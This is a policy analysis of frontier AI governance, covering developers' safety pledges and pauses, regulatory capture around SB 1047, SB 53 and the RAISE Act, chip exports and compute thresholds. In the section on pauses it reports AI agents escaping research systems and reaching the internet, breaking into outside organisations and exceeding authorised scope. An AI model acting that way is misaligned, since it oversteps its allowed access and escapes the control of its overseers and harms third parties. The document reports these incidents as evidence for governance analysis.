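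OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra has since reached that level, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what OpenAI would do now.

Other companies have weakened their commitments too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

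The law may not hold a developer to all of its own rules, because the developer can put its legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53, and the document is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law's requirements differ from its policy. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its official framework, but breaking a more ambitious promise made only in a voluntary policy probably doesn't carry the same penalty.

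### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers also accepted some costs in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its internal tests could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

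OpenAI's own rules help explain the August pause. For a model at the Critical level, its framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which also gave the company legal and reputational reasons to be careful. The pause is consistent with OpenAI following its rules, but it doesn't show that the company would have followed them without the attack.

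In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a new escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* report that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

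Danger is a convincing explanation for this pause. OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Some of the harm could have fallen on OpenAI, since these were its own machines, and a company has much more reason to fix a problem that could hurt it than one that hurts only strangers. OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits, because it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

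A share sale may have mattered too. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a scandal that cut the company's value by 1% would cost its owners about $14 billion. But investors are also paying for growth, and a long delay could cost them more. A share sale therefore gives a developer a reason to fix a visible problem quickly, but not necessarily to wait until it understands a less visible one.

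OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The best explanation for the decision may be that customers could be the first victims of an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier Astra model in the meantime, which made the delay cheaper. This case doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable model that mainly endangered people who had never used it.

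Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. It had already disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its policy does not appear to have required this pause, since its commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models. A developer can therefore be cautious without a binding pledge, at least just after an accident has revealed the danger.

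The August pauses probably overlapped, so each company fell less far behind the other than it would have by stopping alone. Even a developer acting independently may find it easier to pause when a competitor has the same problem. All these decisions came after agents had broken into outside systems, and the pauses lasted days or weeks. The decisions are good evidence that developers will accept a short, limited setback after a public failure, but much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay because of a risk that had not yet harmed anyone.

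### Studies of kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so publicly. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, so Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence about openness than about security. A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish an impressive procedure and not follow it.

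The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses US letter grades, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Developer | Score | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
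| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight developers with an earlier grade did worse, and only Meta improved. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the area that deals with the most extreme risks. However, the index measures reviewers' opinions of a company's practices, so a company that promised very little can keep every promise and still get an F. The publisher also campaigns on these risks, so its standards may be stricter than those of a typical customer or regulator.

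The large differences between companies' scores suggest that competition doesn't push them all to the same level. Anthropic and OpenAI face intense competition and still scored well above xAI. Mistral, a French company, came last, even though the Future of Life Institute notes that the EU leads in AI safety regulation. But the European Commission could not fine companies under its rules for general-purpose models until August, a month after the index came out, so Mistral's grade is weak evidence of how well enforcement works.

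Companies' own compliance records are also evidence of whether they follow their rules. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It considered the effect on safety minimal. Its current policy calls for roughly annual outside reviews, which check whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its models were safe.

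### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful test would be a case in which a developer found a serious problem before any accident, while a close rival was about to launch. If the developer delayed its release for months, and there were records of its safety staff's advice, the decision and the lost sales, commercial pressure would look much weaker than the race model suggests. If it instead lowered its safety threshold and restored it once the rival had fallen behind, that would be strong evidence for the race model.

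Some of the records needed to answer this question may soon exist. California requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks, so researchers could compare the dates of those changes with the dates of share sales and rivals' launches. Outside evaluators working within the companies could record how often executives reject a recommendation to delay. Insurers could disclose whether developers that test more pay lower premiums. If the discount is much smaller than what a developer would earn by launching earlier, insurance isn't changing the decision.

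## Do lobbying, elections and national rivalry shape what governments require?

Legislators need votes and campaign money, officials depend on companies for information, and presidents want to stay ahead of China. Any of these pressures can change a rule for reasons largely unrelated to how well it would work.

### How researchers look for capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This definition excludes lobbying that fails and lobbying that leads to policy in the public interest.

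In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions officials discuss. Experts described direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10. In 9, they described "information management", in which a company withholds information about its models or selects what officials learn. Most experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

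Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured. But there were only 17 of them, chosen partly for convenience, so their views can't show how common industry influence is, and they spoke before any state had passed a frontier law. Industry already had a large advantage in lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

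Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news coverage of major AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can record many attempts at influence but seldom show what officials would have decided without them. Comparing a proposal with the final decision gives a better idea of what the pressure achieved.

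### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that passed in August 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a covered model down before they started training it. They could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

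Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the tech industry's intense lobbying campaign to defeat it. Some Democrats also had doubts. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California, according to CoinGeek.

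Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and would no longer face criminal penalties for false statements to the authorities. Wiener also dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

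Many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, though Wiener did not accept all of the suggestions, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Brookings considers the most significant change to be one Anthropic requested, which stopped the Attorney General from suing over careless safety practices until harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text seems to restrict the Attorney General a little less, because it reserves the main penalties for cases of actual or imminent harm but allows the Attorney General to seek a court order without that condition.

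One amendment made the bill's requirements more transparent. The bill had required developers to send their safety plans and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. With that division eliminated, developers would have to publish redacted versions instead, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on a campaign website.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left developers with no binding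 restrictions from American policymakers.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. He was therefore willing to accept a law aimed at the largest models. SB 53 differed from the earlier bill mainly in what it required.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
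| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Required | Not required |
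| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure rules. The duties it dropped would have cost companies money or could have kept a model off the market. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. The veto and the new law are consistent with industry lobbying, the academics' advice, or both.

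### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Like SB 1047, it banned unreasonably risky deployments, and its maximum penalties matched those SB 1047 would have set for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul secured removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. The version that passed applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, but the amended version uses California's revenue threshold instead. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which the industry might have wanted removed.

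Hochul presented the final law as a common benchmark with California. Matching rules save companies work and address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The aim of matching California is a reasonable explanation for most of the changes, including the lower penalty for a first violation. If so, any pressure that weakened California's law would also have weakened New York's, even if nobody had lobbied Hochul.

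Campaign money is a less certain cause of the amendments. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025, four months before Hochul signed the bill. It spent millions of dollars against Bores in a congressional primary in June 2026. That was too late to influence the amendments, though the threat of such spending may have influenced them.

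### Nvidia's H200 chips

The H200 decision is stronger evidence that a company changed what a government allowed, because Nvidia asked for looser rules and got them. It had already won a smaller concession. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its less powerful H20 chip to China. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government promised to approve the sales (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

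Trade talks added to the pressure from lobbying. The United States wanted China to sell it more rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers use in many high-tech products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H20 restrictions had been a "negotiating chip" in the talks, although officials had previously insisted that the controls were not up for discussion.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, after what Lau and colleagues describe as months of lobbying by Huang. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips would pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% duty there. Officials apparently concluded that limited sales could slow China's efforts to make its own chips without giving up the American lead.

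The duty gives the government a direct financial interest in approving exports, since even a licence that is bad for national security would bring in revenue, while a refusal brings in none. This makes the government a less neutral judge, though it doesn't prove that money influenced any particular licence.

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. They show that companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*).

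Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, received approval for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review.

No chips had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The decision therefore changed what Nvidia was allowed to sell much more than how much computing power China had. Beijing may have been part of the reason so few chips shipped. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Chinese regulators were considering limits on H200 imports and might require buyers to invest in Chinese chips too.

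Nvidia had less success in Congress, where leaders have cleared three chip measures for the annual defence bill. The licensing records were one cause, but Nvidia was also already under scrutiny over smuggling, and in November Trump pressed its directors to reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that five Democratic senators demanded an explanation for the intervention. A company with great influence over a president can still lose in Congress, particularly when both parties see its main foreign customers as a threat.

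### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the regulation debate. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

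Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These success rates, 59% and 85%, are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Contested general elections received only 5% of the two networks' direct spending, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

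Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered. NDTV Profit reports that Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite more than $4 million in support from the network. Two House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after the network's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 supporting them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. All three were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so they might have lost regardless of their supporters' views on AI. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

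Alex Bores's primary was the network's best-known success. It spent $8 million against him and he lost, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat could still frighten other legislators who are thinking of sponsoring an AI law. The race also cost the network a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled after many OpenAI employees objected.

Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI regulation. Donors also tend to choose politicians who already agree with them. In Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future said it was supporting "proven legislative champions". Its candidates included Jay Obernolte, who went on to sponsor the FRONTIER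 Act, but its support for him is not evidence that it bought his views on preemption.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. He will join Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

### What voters want and what Democrats have promised

Voters generally want more regulation. Hendrix reports that in a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

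It is less clear how much this decided the election. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But HR NEWS reports that in pre-election polls, voters did not rank AI among the issues most likely to decide their vote. Someone worried about electricity bills might call data centres a major factor without having an opinion on model audits. The polls show broad support for tighter rules, but not which frontier rules people would choose.

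Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Their leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Congress will issue many subpoenas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

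Democrats will find it easier to investigate than to pass laws. A committee can issue a subpoena without the president's approval, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than they have, and Trump could veto them. The party is also divided over how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

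The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of government in six more states. Companies are adapting to the new majority, and Nvidia has been looking for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

### Do legislators simply need the industry's knowledge?

Companies may influence rules mainly because legislators need their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that policymakers seek this expertise but warns that the dominant companies supplying it are "not disinterested". Their advice can be accurate and still leave out information that would support a stricter rule.

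In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling their information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then counted the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources.

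These results also weaken the claim that industry is the main source of published evidence. But a company's most valuable knowledge may come from its own unpublished tests, which citation counts would miss. The study also leaves out private meetings, where companies may be more persuasive. An interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry.

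The type of change a company wins can help separate knowledge from self-interest. When Wiener set a compute threshold for fine-tuned models, he needed technical advice about how much extra training makes a new model. Choosing between a $1 million fine and a $10 million fine doesn't require an understanding of neural networks. The removal of New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployments falls in between. Developers may know that such a risk is hard to measure, but they also benefit from not having to measure it.

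Groups other than frontier developers also have an interest in how AI is regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens established groups such as doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies, which could press a central regulator to protect them. It also argues that large technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers to competitors. Strict rules on a medical chatbot may therefore reflect doctors' influence, just as weak frontier rules may reflect the influence of frontier developers.

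### China as a reason for looser and tighter rules

AI companies regularly tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, according to interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues. Critics of stricter rules made the same argument during the midterms. But the rivalry can also justify new duties for American developers. SB 1047 would have required them to protect their models against sophisticated, well-funded attackers, a description that fits foreign intelligence services. Newsom vetoed the bill without mentioning China.

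Both sides in the H200 dispute want to preserve the American lead, but they disagree about whether the sales would do more to hold back Chinese chipmakers or to help Chinese AI developers. If Beijing limits imports to protect its own chipmakers, the case for selling weakens, because China will keep developing alternatives anyway. Opponents would also have less to fear, because fewer chips would reach China.

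A legislator can therefore cite China to argue for or against almost any rule. For chip sales, at least, Congress can use Mast's records to test the argument against the number of chips that officials approved.

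## Is training compute a good test of which models to regulate?

Legislators have to decide which models a law covers before anyone knows how dangerous those models are. Most have used training compute to decide. If that is the wrong measure, a law could fail to cover a model that causes a disaster and impose compliance costs on a company whose model is harmless.

### Why legislators chose compute

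Training compute predicts a model's capability, but only roughly. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that models trained with more compute usually have a lower "loss", meaning they make smaller errors when predicting text. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them in more ways and rely on them more. Each of these relationships is approximate, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

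The practical advantages of training compute are clearer. Developers plan and budget big training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts its compute to escape a law will usually get a worse model, whereas it could lower a benchmark score without changing much else. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use the measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

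Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and didn't count the cost of staff or earlier experiments.

### Working out the number

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on can estimate the compute with a rule of thumb:

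training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes, often parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The model would cross that threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the US threshold of 10^26. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade report, cites the same estimate from an Austrian regulator.

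A developer can also work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and running time.

### Where the American threshold came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government if they were training or planning to train a model above it. They also had to report their security measures and the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

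Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold had already appeared in California's SB 1047, and it now defines a frontier model in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no machine learning research had found models above 10^26 especially likely to be catastrophic. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

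As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler. By November 2026, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks was associating leading models with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, leading models now use about ten times as much training compute as a 10^26 threshold.

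### What counts towards the threshold

Developers keep training a model after the main run, called "pre-training", sometimes on synthetic data written by other models. The rules treat this work differently.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Compute used to train the model, with no separate rule for fine-tuning in the definition |
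| EU AI Act | 10^25 for systemic risk | All work meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Training compute, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model already covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications |
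| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications |

The fine-tuning threshold for SB 1047 is taken from a California State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's rule. The EU's list of what to count is in a recital, the explanatory part of the act.

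These differences could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to produce synthetic data. If California counted all three, as the EU would, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and SB 53 would cover the model. But SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and without it the total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

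Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a regulator would have to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a developer might count the repeated work once or twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute spent running it might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so one might regulate a model that the other exempts. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever answer kept their models below the threshold.

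Training compute is also a problematic test when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that compute. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model under SB 53, because the original run counts. But according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*), the act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, so the start-up seems to be exempt. The New York State Senate's text uses the same words. The FRONTIER Act's definition omits them, so the start-up's position under that bill is less clear.

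The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modification that uses much less compute could still remove a model's safeguards.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that measuring every modified version would be impractical. The argument about fine-tuning has weakened since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that work after pre-training took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. Counting this work, as the newer laws do, now looks like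 the better choice, even though it makes the total harder to define.

### Does compute still track capability?

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the European threshold. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, and at the slow end the same performance would still need about 1.7 × 10^25. The data ends before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, so the estimate is only a rough guide to 2026.

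New training methods have also weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. This is good evidence against ranking models by compute, but weaker evidence against a compute threshold, which would still work if both models were above it. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs.

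Caputo (2025) explains that as long as developers rely on ever larger pre-training runs, regulators can track which companies are buying enough hardware for them and roughly predict how capable the next models will be. This advance warning becomes less reliable if progress comes from other sources.

Compute spent when people use a model can also make it more capable. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model does 1.4 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is a hundred times as many as it needs to write 1,000 tokens, but its training compute stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at maths and coding, was almost certainly trained with fewer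 than 10^26 operations.

The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it by using more compute to produce its answers. But a model eventually stops improving however long it runs, and Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much compute without a lot of further research. Legislators could try to count the compute used for answers too, but the total would depend on how customers used the model, so a developer couldn't know before release whether the law would cover the model.

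Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is another way to stay below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models made by distillation, according to a National Law Review account written before the amendments took effect. The amended definition appears to follow California's, which has no clause on distillation.

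Researchers can see that some capable models need less compute than others, but they can't measure how many dangerous models the American threshold now misses, because developers seldom publish the size or training data of their closed models. There seem to be no reliable public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, and even Sacks's figure of 10^27 is only a round number.

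### More models above a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning give median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise faster every year, which would leave regulators less time for each model. The forecasts don't show how many companies would be covered, since a single developer can release several models a year.

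A threshold could instead move with the frontier, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would be easier for a regulator to manage. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would no longer be covered once a competitor had trained one with twenty times the compute, even though it would be just as dangerous.

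Heim and Koessler suggest that officials might raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to be safe, or if falling costs bring too many small companies under it. Officials might lower it if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The official would still have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold.

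### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve attention. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. Hospitals similarly use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a scan. The blood test can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as doctors don't operate based on its result alone.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, rejects fixed compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her judgement that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that her critique lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. If crossing a threshold only leads to closer scrutiny, compute doesn't have to be a precise measure of risk.

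Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a developer can show the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk and escape the extra duties. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody may ever examine. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating a smaller model based on other evidence, such as its number of users. California has no similar power under SB 53, although the legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Hooker's criticism is therefore more serious for the American laws than for the European one.

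### Testing the company or the model's abilities

Revenue is easier to check than compute and shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. SB 53 uses both revenue and compute, and it counts affiliates' revenue so that a rich parent company can't avoid the law by putting its AI lab in a separate business.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A spending figure should need fewer updates than a technical one, because companies change more slowly than models. Regulators could also examine dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method or hundreds of small models working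 together on an attack.

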